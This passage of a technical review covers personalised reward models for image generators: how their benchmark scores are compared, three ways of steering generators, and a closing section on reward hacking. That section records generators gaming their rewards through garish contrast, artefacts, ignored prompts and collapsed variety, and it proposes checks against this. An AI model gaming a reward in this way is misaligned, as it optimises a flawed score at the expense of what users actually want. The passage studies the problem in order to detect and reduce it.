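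Two of the scores for partial versions of PIGReward, 56.9% and 70.8%, don't fit either total. Both fit 72 pairs, so those versions may have been tested on a different set, which would make it harder to judge how much each training stage contributes.

Some baselines score far below 50% when choosing between two images, possibly because ties earn no points. On PIGBench, PickScore scored 51.9% with ties and 17.0% without. These figures would fit a test of 53 pairs, with 9 right, 7 wrong and 37 tied, if a tie earned half a point in the first figure and nothing in the second. Leaving out the tied pairs would instead give PickScore 9 out of 16, or 56%. HPS v2's scores of 50.1% and 6.7% on Pick-a-Pic fit the same scoring rule, with ties on about 87% of pairs.

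PickScore and HPS v2 produce scores with many decimal places, so exact ties should be very rare. The test probably counted small differences as ties, which penalises any model whose scores cover a narrow range. But this rule doesn't fit every entry, because PIGReward's accuracy on PIGBench is slightly higher without ties, which couldn't happen if ties only lost points.

LLaVA-Reward, a population model, scored 25.6% on PIP with ties and 25.5% without, so ties can't explain the results. Reversing its answers would give about 74%, close to PIGReward's 77.8%, without using any information about the user. Unless the test counted many missing answers as errors, some general visual difference must separate the preferred images from the rejected ones. Lee and colleagues could have introduced this difference when they built the pairs, because PIP records no dislikes and the rejected images had to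 come from somewhere other than the users' own judgements. PIGReward's result on PIP is therefore weak evidence that it predicts personal taste.

The PASTA result is more plausible but mostly reflects shared preferences, since a population model reached 69.9% without user history. On Pick-a-Pic, PIGReward leads the best baseline by only about two points. PIGBench gives the best evidence that PIGReward captures personal taste. The most useful next step would be a larger test with the same kind of images.

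### Why accuracies from different papers can't be ranked

Xu, Zhou and colleagues also used Pick-a-Pic to test PreferThinker, with several of the same baselines as Lee and colleagues, but the scores are very different.

| Model tested on Pick-a-Pic | Lee and colleagues | Xu, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 51.0% | 67.9% |
| HPS v2 | 50.1% | 63.3% |
| ImageReward | 49.6% | 60.7% |
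| GPT-4o with the user's past images | 46.9% | 65.7% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 59.9% | 60.5% |

PickScore's results in the two papers differ by 17 points, far more than most competing methods differ from each other. PIGReward's 63.8% is higher than PickScore's result in one paper but lower than its result in the other. We therefore can't conclude that PreferThinker, with 65.7%, is better than PIGReward. How the papers treat ties probably explains part of the 17-point gap, and their choice of users and pairs may explain the rest.

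User selection can change results greatly. Bai and colleagues report that PAT's 77% comes from 631 of the most active Pick-a-Pic users, while PAMELA's 66.3% comes from 27 people the model had never seen. Some researchers also remove inconsistent people. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* excluded anyone whose first and second ratings of the same images correlated below 0.5. This is reasonable in a study of genetics, but in a test of a reward model it would raise the accuracy ceiling and hide how the model performs for less consistent users.

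The mix of people and images affects the results even when the selection rule is the same. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* found that accuracy varied considerably with the makeup of the rater group, and that individual taste played a larger part in ratings of artworks than of photographs. Personalisation therefore has more room to improve predictions on artworks.

Models also receive different amounts of history, so a method may look better only because it had more information about each person. PIGReward had eight past examples per user on Pick-a-Pic, five on PIP and four on PASTA. PAMELA's unseen users supplied 15 ratings each, and most of PAT's users had more than 60 training pairs.

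In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both by comparing pairs and by rating each one separately. They agreed more when comparing pairs in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and visual quality. Direct choices may therefore be a less noisy test of a model than preferences inferred from ratings.

To find out which of two models is better, a developer has to test both on the same users and image pairs, with the same history for each user and the same rule for ties. Having the users judge some of the pairs again a few weeks later would also show how consistent their choices are, and therefore how close the better model comes to the highest accuracy it could reach.

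## Steering an image generator with a personal reward

A developer can also use a reward model that predicts a user's choices to change which images that user gets. One way is to generate several images and keep the highest-scoring one, but this only selects from what the generator already produces. To steer the generator towards the user's taste, the developer can rewrite the prompt, adjust the random noise from which the image starts, or train the generator to take the user into account.

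### Rewriting the prompt

Maerten and colleagues steer images with the PAMELA predictor by trial and error. For each prompt and user, the loop works as follows:

1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes 20 variants of the prompt. Its instructions are to vary lighting, composition, colour, mood and camera settings while keeping the content the same.
2. Flux 2 generates an image from each variant.
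3. The predictor estimates how the user would rate each image.
4. The language model receives the best prompt and its score, then writes 20 more variants.

The loop runs for up to five rounds and stops early if two rounds in a row bring no improvement. Producing one final picture can therefore require generating 100 images, each with 50 denoising steps. But the method works with any generator that accepts a prompt, including commercial ones whose parameters are secret. Users can also read and correct the final prompt.

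Telling the language model to preserve the content doesn't always work. One test prompt described raw concrete walls with fig trees and trailing plants, and specified a contrast between cold grey stone and living green. The loop moved the scene to a foggy forest in warm golden light for one user, and to a city street at sunset for another. Both pictures may suit the users' tastes, but neither quite matches the prompt.

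When Maerten and colleagues ran the loop a second time, it again produced a forest for the first user and a city street for the second. The results therefore don't depend on chance wording by the language model. But both runs used the same predictor and the same image noise, so an error in the predictor would recur just as reliably as a real preference.

A language model can also rewrite the prompt directly from a list of the user's tastes, with no reward model. Salehi and colleagues tried this and found that the new prompts were often too long, and that they sometimes left out some of the user's tastes or a key part of the original request. Their own system, ViPer, instead changes the list of numbers that encodes the prompt:

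steered encoding = encoding(prompt) + s × (encoding(likes) − encoding(dislikes))

The user sets s with a slider, from 0 for no personalisation to 1 for full personalisation. ViPer applies a similar contrast during denoising. This needs no search or further training of the generator. However, the text encoder accepts only 77 tokens (words or parts of words), so a long list of tastes may not fit.

PIGReward moves the computation needed for searching into training. Lee and colleagues train a language model to expand short prompts for a given user. The language model writes two versions of a prompt, a generator makes an image from each, and PIGReward predicts which image the user would prefer. Direct preference optimisation then makes the language model more likely to write the winning version. After training, each request needs only one rewrite and one image.

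Lee and colleagues asked the people who had ranked the PIGBench images to judge the results. These users preferred the personalised images to those made from the original prompts or from prompts rewritten by Promptist, a general-purpose prompt improver. This is better evidence than the automatic test, in which PIGReward scored images it had helped optimise. But the users didn't compare their images with images personalised for someone else, so part of the gain could come from prompts that would please anyone.

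### Optimising the starting noise

PAT, the weighted-sum system, leaves the prompt and the generator unchanged and looks for better starting noise. Bai and colleagues use a sampling method that adds no randomness after the start, so the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the image. The method has four steps:

1. Draw random noise and generate an image from it.
2. Score the image with the user's reward.
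3. Calculate how a small change to each number in the noise would change the score. This requires working backwards through the reward model and every denoising step.
4. Move the noise slightly in the direction that raises the score, then generate again.

In its simplest form, the update is:

new noise = old noise + step size × gradient of r_u(prompt, image)

The gradient is the list of effects from the third step. Bai and colleagues repeat the update 30 times on Stable Diffusion 3.5, with 30 denoising steps each time. One finished image therefore takes about 900 denoising steps plus the backward calculations, compared with 30 for an ordinary image.

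With Bai and colleagues' settings, each number in the noise moves by roughly 0.005 per update, or about 0.15 over the whole run, which is small compared with the numbers' typical size of around 1. The search therefore explores variations on the first draw rather than everything the generator could make. The short run is also the main safeguard against noise that the generator would rarely encounter, because the objective doesn't penalise it.

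This route requires access to the generator's parameters and a reward with a usable gradient. PAT's weighted sum has one, but PIGReward's written verdicts don't provide one directly. But adding a user only requires fitting 50 weights. The generator needs no retraining, and a developer could switch to a newer one and keep the same reward.

### Training one generator for many users

Training a separate generator for every user would be expensive, so some researchers train one generator that takes information about the user as an extra input. PPD, the system that Dang and colleagues built, starts from this objective:

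maximise: average of r_u(prompt, image) − β × D(p_u, p_ref)

Here p_ref gives the probability of each image under the original generator, and p_u gives its probability under the generator tuned to user u. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_u / p_ref) over the tuned generator's images. It is zero if the two generators behave identically, and it grows as the tuned one concentrates on images that the original rarely makes. The constant β sets the price of moving away from the original. The best possible p_u is:

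p_u(image) ∝ p_ref(image) × exp(r_u(prompt, image) / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose the original generator produces vivid landscapes 20% of the time and muted ones 80%. Maya's reward is two points higher for vivid landscapes than for muted ones, and Tom's is two points lower.

| β | Vivid landscapes for Maya | Vivid landscapes for Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 8% |
| 1 | 65% | 3% |
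| 0.5 | 93% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 0.01% |

At β = 1, always giving Maya vivid landscapes would earn two points but incur a penalty of 1.61, for a net score of 0.39. Leaving the generator alone would score 0.40. Giving her vivid landscapes 65% of the time scores 0.82, the highest possible score. A smaller β reduces the penalty and strengthens the personalisation, but it also gives errors in the reward more influence.

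PPD doesn't need a separate reward model to pursue this objective. Rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of the two generators:

r_u(prompt, image) = β log(p_u(image) / p_ref(image)) + a constant

The constant depends on the prompt and the user, so it is the same for both images in a pair and cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(user u prefers A to B) = sigmoid(β [log(p_u(A) / p_ref(A)) − log(p_u(B) / p_ref(B))])

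Developers can therefore train the generator directly on users' recorded choices. This should make it more likely than the original generator to produce the chosen images and less likely to produce the rejected ones.

A diffusion model can't easily calculate the exact probability of an image, so Dang and colleagues use its denoising error instead. They add noise to both images in a pair, then compare how well the tuned and original generators predict that noise. Suppose the original has an error of 0.10 on each image, and the tuned generator has 0.08 on the chosen image and 0.11 on the rejected one. The 0.03 gap between the tuned generator's two errors counts in its favour. But errors of 0.12 and 0.15 would count just as much, even though the tuned generator would then be worse than the original on both images.

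PPD builds a user embedding from four of the user's past choices. A vision-language model describes the images and writes a profile of the user's taste, and the embedding is the model's internal activations at the end of that profile. New layers with about 150 million parameters feed the embedding into Stable Cascade, an openly available generator whose parameters stay fixed. According to the supplement by Dang and colleagues, one pass through the training data took about two hours on eight high-end processors. Once trained, PPD needs no further training for a new user.

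Sharing one generator among users makes it less effective for each of them. Dang and colleagues created three simulated users, each of whom judged images by a different automatic score. Depending on the score, the shared generator improved 54% to 77% as much as a generator trained for that score alone. It could also blend the three tastes, although it had trained on each one separately.

The choice of β is another weakness. Dang and colleagues had no automatic measure of how well images suited individual users, so they chose the β that gave the highest PickScore, which may favour images with broad appeal over those that suit the user.

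*Premier* presents a system of the same name that gives each user an embedding, trained so that the Flux 1 generator becomes better at reconstructing images the user liked. It uses no reward model or rejected images. With this training alone, the generator learned general preferences and made similar images for everyone, so Premier's training also pushes users apart. Without that part of the training, its images fell from 0.69 to 0.45 on ViPer's automatic estimate of how much a user would like an image. Ordinary Flux 1 images scored 0.40. But pushing users apart whether or not their tastes differ may exaggerate small differences.

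A model that learns a user's taste only from liked images can also copy the subjects of those images. In one of Premier's tests, the "users" were collections of pictures from games and cartoons, including Genshin Impact. The generated figures closely resembled the original characters, which may not be what someone wants if they only like the drawing style.

### What each route costs

| Route | What a new user requires | Work for each finished image | Access to the generator |
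|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt search (PAMELA) | About 15 ratings | Up to 100 images | Prompts only |
| Trained prompt writer (PIGReward) | A few past choices, possibly more training | One rewrite and one image | Prompts only |
| Noise optimisation (PAT) | Enough choices to fit 50 weights | 30 images plus backward calculations | Full parameters |
| Conditioned generator (PPD) | Four choices | About the same as an ordinary image | Full parameters |
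| Conditioned generator (Premier) | Eight liked images and 30 minutes of training | One image plus about a second | Full parameters |

Premier's embedding takes up 61 kilobytes per user. The usual alternative is a LoRA, a small add-on trained separately for each user. In the same tests, each LoRA took 1.2 hours to train and occupied 10.7 megabytes. Premier also needs 1.8 gigabytes for its shared parts, so it uses less storage than LoRAs once a service has more than about 170 users. The LoRAs scored slightly higher on ViPer's estimate but followed prompts less well. For example, one produced two aeroplanes when the prompt specified three.

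Prompt search is a sensible starting point for a developer who wants to test a reward without modifying the generator. For a service with many regular users, a conditioned generator takes less compute to run because most of the computation happens in advance. Noise optimisation suits occasional images where the prompt has to stay exactly as the user wrote it.

### Whether PAMELA's users preferred their own images

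Maerten and colleagues tested PAMELA's steering on six people whose ratings had helped train the predictor. Each of 18 prompts had nine images: the original, one tuned to each of the six people, one tuned with HPSv3, and one tuned with Q-Align (a general image-quality model). In 7,650 comparisons, participants chose which of two images they preferred, without knowing how either was made.

Maerten and colleagues converted the choices into Elo scores, the type of rating used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that the first image wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is its lead in points. The last column of the table uses this formula.

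| Image | Elo score | Expected wins against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| Tuned to another user | 1038 | 53% |
| Original | 1016 | — |
| Tuned with HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Tuned with Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

Images tuned to the viewer scored 49 points above the original, and images tuned to another user scored 22 points above it. The 22 points are a general gain, which could come from better lighting or more detailed prompts. The remaining 27 points are the advantage of tuning to the viewer, equivalent to winning about 54% of comparisons against an image tuned to another user, where chance would give 50%.

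Even the 27 points may overstate the value of personalisation. Maya's own image could have won partly because the one tuned to Tom put her off. A fairer comparison would be with an image tuned using the same predictor but no user information. If that image also scored 1065, personalising would have brought Maya no benefit over good general steering.

The size of the advantage is uncertain too. If participants saw every pair equally often, only about 1,060 comparisons would have put a viewer's own image directly against someone else's. If those comparisons were independent, the standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points, and a result of 54% would be unlikely to come from chance. But the comparisons came from six people, and another six might show a larger or smaller advantage. Maerten and colleagues say they chose users with diverging tastes for their steering experiments. If that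 applies here, the advantage would probably be smaller between typical users. New users might also benefit less, since the predictor was less accurate for them.

Raising a reward model's score can make images worse. Images steered with HPSv3 or Q-Align lost to the originals, even though HPSv3 had predicted people's ratings almost as well as PAMELA.

### Why AI judges give such different results

Bai and colleagues evaluated PAT by generating ten images for each of 631 users and having an AI judge, GPT-5.5, compare each one with an image from unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5. PAT won 63.0% of these comparisons, their reproduction of PPD won 58.5%, and adding a written profile of the user to the prompt won 55.7%. Dang and colleagues report a higher win rate for PPD over its own base generator. The figure is 76% in their abstract but 81% in their detailed results, with 83% for 277 seen users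 and 78% for 192 unseen users.

Dang and colleagues asked their judge to consider visual quality as well as style, while Bai and colleagues told theirs to ignore quality and consider only subject and style. PPD trains on human choices, which often favour better-made images, so it could win some comparisons in the first test through a general improvement in quality.

Dang and colleagues also showed the judge every pair twice, in opposite orders, and dropped pairs on which its answer changed. This is a good way to remove bias towards the first image, but it makes a lead look larger. Suppose PPD wins 50 out of 100 pairs in both orders, loses 15 in both, and the judge's answer changes on the other 35. Dropping those 35 gives a win rate of 77%, while counting each as half a win gives 67.5%.

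The original PPD also ran on a different image generator, Stable Cascade, which may have left more room for improvement than Stable Diffusion 3.5. Bai and colleagues used a different vision-language model to describe users, too. The 58.5% result therefore doesn't contradict the 76% result, and neither measures how often real users would prefer PPD's images.

The comparison with PPD, which PAT beats by 4.5 points, is fairer because the same judge scored both. But PAT had learned from at least 11 choices per user, and usually more than 60, while PPD received four. PAT also used far more computation per image. A useful test would be to compare PAT's method with generating 30 ordinary images and keeping the one with the highest personal reward.

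Another problem is how the judge in PAT's test represents the user. The judge, GPT-5.5, first looked at ten image pairs with the user's choices and wrote a profile of the subjects and styles the user seemed to like. It then chose whichever new image fitted that profile better. Suppose Maya's profile lists mist and muted colours. One image shows a lake under light mist, and in another, fog almost hides the lake. The second arguably fits the profile better, but Maya may prefer the first. She would also notice a badly drawn boat, which the judge has instructions to ignore.

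PAT may have another advantage with this judge. The instructions for writing the profile list 21 aspects of an image, such as art style, brushstrokes and mood. The attributes behind PAT's scores also fall into 21 categories, which appear to be the same ones. An image that strongly displays those attributes could win even if the user likes pictures for other reasons.

Some evidence supports a personal effect. PAT's images did no better than the originals on four general measures, winning between 45.4% and 52.0% of comparisons, so a broad improvement in quality probably doesn't explain the 63.0%. Putting a profile into the prompt gained less than PAT did, which suggests the judge doesn't reward every attempt to match a profile equally. However, a different model produced that profile from only four choices, so it may have differed from the judge's.

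The accuracy of AI judges is also unclear. Dang and colleagues' judge matched 83% of real choices, excluding pairs on which it changed its answer. The judge is identified as GPT-4o in the main paper but as GPT-4o mini in the supplement. In the Pick-a-Pic tests compared earlier, GPT-4o was wrong at least a third of the time. If a judge's mistakes are random, they pull win rates towards 50% and make a real benefit look smaller. If the judge mistakenly favours images that look like the profile, this bias could produce PAT's entire 13-point lead over chance.

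Using human judges doesn't solve this problem if they aren't the users. In *Visual Personalization Turing Test*, Abdal, Burgess and colleagues (2026) asked whether an image looks like something a particular person might create or share. They invented 10,000 people and described each one's pictures in text. Twenty annotators then gave about 6,000 ratings of how well generated images matched some of these people. An AI judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human ones, so the judge can partly replace human annotators in this task. But because the people are invented, the ratings measure how well an image fits a description and can't show whether a user likes it.

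Premier's user study has a similar limitation, because its forty expert raters had to guess someone else's taste. They saw six images that a user had liked, then chose which of two new images better suited that user and the prompt. They preferred Premier's images to those of its competitors.

### A swapped-user test

The best test of personal steering is to ask real users to choose between an image tuned to them and one tuned to someone else, without labels. Salehi and colleagues ran an early version of this test with 20 people. For each of about 15 prompts, a participant ranked eight images, one made for them and seven made for other participants. Participants ranked their own image first 65.4% of the time, while guessing would give 12.5%. When the other seven images were not personalised, the figure rose to 86.1%.

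This is a much larger effect than PAMELA's. If the other seven images were equally appealing, 65.4% would correspond to being preferred to any one of them about 93% of the time, compared with 54% for PAMELA. ViPer made bolder changes to art style, which should be easier to tell apart than changes in lighting or camera angle. Its participants had also described their tastes in writing, so they may have recognised what they had asked for. Salehi and colleagues say they tried to limit the overlap between participants' tastes, which would also make the task easier.

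A developer could run a stricter version as follows:

1. Recruit users whose choices did not train the shared parts of the reward model. Pair them at random, so that the test includes people with similar tastes.

2. Write new prompts and tune one image to each member of a pair. Use the same generator, starting noise and amount of computation for both.

3. Show both images to both people, in random order and with ties allowed. If Maya's image is simply better made, she and Tom will both choose it. That counts as one win and one loss for personalisation, so the average stays at 50%. Only a difference between their preferences can raise it.

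4. Add an image tuned by the same reward model without user information, and compare each person's own image with that one. This shows whether personalisation improves on good general steering or merely avoids the harm of using the wrong person's taste.

5. Wait a week or more between collecting a user's preferences and running the test, so that they are less likely to recognise their own requests.

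6. Calculate a win rate for each user, then average across users. Detecting a true rate of 54% with 80% probability takes about 1,200 independent comparisons. Ten comparisons from each of 120 people would be a reasonable minimum, and a developer should recruit more if results vary widely between people.

AI judges can still help during development, when testing every version on people would be too slow. A developer could swap users here too, by having the judge compare Maya's and Tom's images first with one person's profile and then with the other's. Before relying on the results, the developer should check how often the judge's choices match Maya's and Tom's own choices on the same images.

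## Detecting when the generator exploits the reward

When a generator hacks its reward, the images often improve at first and then get worse while the score keeps rising. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this pattern as over-optimisation. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from generators trained on population rewards. The same mechanism should affect personal rewards, and a reward fitted to a few choices is probably easier to exploit.

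### Visible signs

The most familiar sign of reward exploitation is garish colour and contrast. In *NormGuard*, Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained two generators on PickScore or HPS v2. The variation in brightness within each image rose by 24% to 46%, visible as blown-out highlights and over-sharpened edges.

Another sign of reward exploitation is that the same template recurs whatever the prompt. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, describe generators that converge on a few styles and colours that the reward model scores highly. After training on GenEval, an automatic check that an image contains the requested objects, the generators produced those objects but often left out the backgrounds.

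Artefacts are easier to recognise as faults. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) shows warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody requested.

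The generator may also ignore the prompt. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a prompt for a minimalist picture produced an oily, over-rendered one. The reward model scored it high, but a human scored it low.

Finally, the generator's outputs for a prompt may become nearly identical. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) tuned Stable Diffusion XL on PickScore and prompted it for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn. The images from six different starting noises had almost the same pose and background.

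Some signs of reward hacking are ambiguous when the reward is personal. If a user loves vivid colour, for example, their images should become more vivid. Extra limbs and missing objects are better evidence of hacking because hardly anyone wants them.

### How much of a higher score is real

Even the simplest kind of steering exaggerates its own success. Suppose a developer generates 16 images and keeps the one with the highest score, where:

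score = true liking + error

Suppose also that liking and error are independent and follow bell curves, and that true liking has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so if the error has variance v, the expected gain in score is 1.77 × √(1 + v). Only a fraction 1/(1 + v) of that gain is an increase in true liking, because choosing the highest score also favours images with high error.

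| Error variance v | Accuracy on pairs | Gain in score | Gain in true liking | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 | All |
| 1 | 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 | Half |
| 4 | 65% | 3.95 | 0.79 | One fifth |

The least accurate reward model produces the largest rise in score but the smallest rise in how much users like the images. A developer could correct the exaggerated scores by shrinking them, but the same image would still score highest.

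Searching more candidates doesn't make the result worse in this example. With v = 1 and 1,000 candidates instead of 16, the gain in score is 4.58 and the gain in true liking is 2.29. More generally, if the errors are independent of what the user likes, picking the highest score can't do worse on average than picking at random. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the related point that a reward that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so selection does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the outputs that optimisation produces.

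Liking can fall below its starting point only if the reward model's errors grow as images move away from the training data. Suppose again that Maya's ideal saturation is 6 out of 10 and that her liking drops by one point for each step away from it. All the images in her record have a saturation between 3 and 6, so she always chose the more saturated image in a pair, and the fitted reward rises by one point per step.

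| Saturation | Maya's liking | Reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 13 | 6 |

The reward would predict every held-out choice correctly if the test images also had saturations between 3 and 6. If the generator seldom makes an image with a saturation of 9, choosing the best of 16 images will seldom produce one. Noise optimisation and further training are riskier because they can push the generator towards images it would otherwise rarely make.

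### Why a short record is easier to exploit

A reward fitted to few choices has larger errors. If all the error comes from the shortage of choices, its variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of choices. An error variance of 4 after a user's first five choices would then fall to about 1 after 20, and the share of the gain that is real would rise from a fifth to a half.

In the earlier example of a user with five choices, the fitted reward gave saturation and three coincidental qualities the same weight, 0.53. If steering raises all four by one point, the score rises by 2.12, and three quarters of that rise comes from qualities the user doesn't care about. These false weights differ from user to user, so a developer who looks only at averages across users could miss them.

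Experiments with population rewards also suggest that less accurate reward models are riskier. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four reward models predicted human choices, then trained a generator only on the least accurate, CLIP, which was right 60.3% of the time. The table shows how the scores changed from the original generator. HPS and HP are measures of human preference.

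| Training steps | CLIP | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt, so part of this pattern could be a genuine trade-off between accuracy and appeal. But the last hundred steps were a poor trade, because they raised the CLIP score by less than one per cent and lowered the HP score by more than three per cent.

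### What happened when researchers trained on one reward

In the most systematic study of reward hacking in images, Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an openly available image generator, with reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps. The reward in separate runs was HPS, an object detector, a language model that checks images against prompts, or HPS combined with the detector. Throughout each run, they tracked scores that the generator was not trained on.

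Each run mainly improved the scores most similar to its own reward. The HPS run raised scores for beauty but lowered those for including the right objects, while the detector run raised the object scores and lowered those for beauty. PickScore showed no consistent rise in any run. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still oversaturated, and artefacts appeared in every run.

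Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one image as clean and the other as having artefacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, about the same as guessing, and the best existing reward model did so in 68%. Training a generator on HPS therefore does almost nothing to discourage artefacts such as a sixth finger.

The proposed remedy, ArtifactReward, scores an image by the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure refined the wording of the question using about 200 example images. ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the pairs. The next table shows the effect of adding it to HPS during training, as judged by GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1.

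| Generator | Training reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Janus-Pro | None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| | HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Larger Janus-Pro | None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

As expected, training the larger generator on HPS alone made its images prettier but less realistic. The smaller one improved on all three measures despite its artefacts, perhaps because a weak generator has so many real faults that even a flawed reward helps overall. ArtifactReward made both generators' images more realistic but somewhat less beautiful, probably because the colours became less exaggerated. However, these ratings come from an AI judge, and ArtifactReward also has errors that a generator could learn to exploit if trained for long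 enough.

### Whether a penalty prevents hacking or delays it

The usual safeguard is a divergence penalty, the term β × D in the steering objective, which penalises the generator for moving away from the original. *PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reward model is accurate only for images like those it learned from, so the generator should stay near them.

Liang and colleagues found that the penalty mainly delays hacking. Runs with the penalty gained reward more slowly, but once they reached the same reward as runs without it, their images had similar faults. The researchers judged this by looking at the images and give no figures. The finding is consistent with the formula for the best steered generator, in which β controls how far the generator moves and the reward controls the direction. If the reward is higher for images with missing backgrounds, a larger β only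 reduces how far the generator moves towards them.

*DeRaDiff* (2026) describes three versions of Stable Diffusion XL as severely, moderately and mildly hacked at penalty strengths of 250, 500 and 750. That doesn't contradict Liang and colleagues, because a generator with a weaker penalty would also have optimised the reward further. To show that a penalty does more than delay hacking, researchers have to compare generators that have reached the same reward score.

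Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that the standard penalty acts on individual denoising steps and only indirectly on the finished images. They added a term that either compares the finished images with the original generator's or directly rewards variety among them. At the same reward, this gave up to 29% more diversity than the standard penalty alone.

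Other targeted penalties look promising. Pan and colleagues traced the harsh contrast to denoising updates that had become 5% to 15% too large, and penalised only the excess. This kept most of the reward and improved image quality, as judged by AI models. Stopping training earlier did not explain the improvement. *GARDO* (2025) reports that penalising only the roughly 10% of images with the most uncertain rewards was enough to prevent hacking. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a penalty that adapts during training led to fewer blank white backgrounds while the reward stayed high. Liang and colleagues' finding therefore probably holds for a uniform penalty, but a penalty aimed at a particular fault can improve the images without lowering the score.

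Noise optimisation, the method behind PAT, needs its own safeguard. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) proposes penalising starting noise that would be very unlikely in a random draw. But *MIRA* (2025) shows that tiny changes to the noise can produce very different images, and argues for constraining the images instead. PAT's small changes to the noise therefore don't guarantee that its images stay close to the originals.

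Training on several rewards at once helps when their errors differ. When Liang and colleagues added HPS to the GenEval reward, the missing backgrounds returned. They found that shortcuts could still dominate if training ran long enough, and they also recommend stopping early.

### Losing variety without any error in the reward

Jena and colleagues argue that better reward models would not solve the whole problem. The usual objective is to maximise the average reward. An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so even with a perfect reward, the generator that does best on this objective produces the highest-scoring image for a given prompt every time.

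Suppose a user likes ten landscapes almost equally, with nine scoring 9.9 and one scoring 10, and the original generator makes all ten equally often. Showing only the top one raises the average score from 9.91 to 10, so it is the optimal choice when there is no penalty. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the top landscape would appear 10.9% of the time, and the user would still see all ten. With β = 0.01, it would appear 99.96% of the time.

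Jena and colleagues call this collapse reward hacking. If the user likes the top image best, the generator isn't exploiting an error, but the collapse is still a failure because someone who asks for four pictures doesn't want four copies of the same one. The reward scores one image at a time, so repetition doesn't lower the score.

Chen, Hu and colleagues instead blame biases in the reward model, such as HPS's high scores for glossy images. The two explanations are compatible, since maximising an average makes the images converge and the reward's biases determine what they converge on. A more accurate reward addresses the bias, but the convergence calls for a divergence penalty or a diversity term. A uniform penalty may therefore protect variety better than it protects against a mistaken reward.

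But the right strength for the penalty is hard to find. At a strength of 10, Stable Diffusion XL gave good images but the older Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down, and each setting took 32 hours of processor time to test. Jena and colleagues propose using the original generator for the early denoising steps, which largely determine the composition, and shifting gradually to the tuned one for the details. In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants preferred the images made this way to those from the tuned generator alone, for both diversity and quality.

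### Evidence on personalised rewards

No published study appears to have directly measured hacking of a personalised reward. Doing so would require steering the generator increasingly towards one person's reward and asking that person, at each stage, how much they like the images.

Maerten and colleagues say that PAMELA steers images "without reward-hacking", and support this with example images. Their blind test is better evidence, because steering with PAMELA improved on the original images while steering with HPSv3 or Q-Align made them worse. But the test covered only the results at the end of a search of at most five rounds, so it can't show whether liking had already peaked or would have fallen with more rounds.

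Of the four general measures, PAT had its lowest win rate, 45.4%, on beauty, where Bai and colleagues report that the average score fell from 5.91 to 5.86. With more than 6,000 images, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. PAT may have been exploiting its reward slightly, or it may have been correctly following tastes that differ from the average, and a population score can't distinguish between the two.

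### A monitoring procedure

A developer can check for reward hacking by saving the generator, prompt or noise at regular intervals during steering and running the same checks on each saved version. The numbers below are practical guesses unless they come from a named study.

1. Make a baseline. Write 20 prompts that steering doesn't use, and generate eight images for each with the original generator. Reuse the same starting noise at every later stage, except with noise optimisation, where it should be the starting point.

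2. Score the images with an independent personal reward. Fit it to choices by the same user that the steering reward never saw, and build it on a different image model. In the best-of-16 example with equal variances, a second reward on the same scale with independent errors would show an average gain of 1.25, which is exactly the real gain. If both rewards share an image model, they will share some errors, and the second will also exaggerate. Few users supply enough choices for two good rewards, so average this check over many users.

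3. Add a population reward, but treat a fall as a reason to look at the images, not as proof. In *Reward Score Matching* (2026), PickScore fell slightly late in training on GenEval, which the paper attributes to GenEval favouring simple, unambiguous images. Count individual images as well as taking averages. Ba and colleagues report the share of images that improve on every reward at once, and even with their own method only 17% improved on all four.

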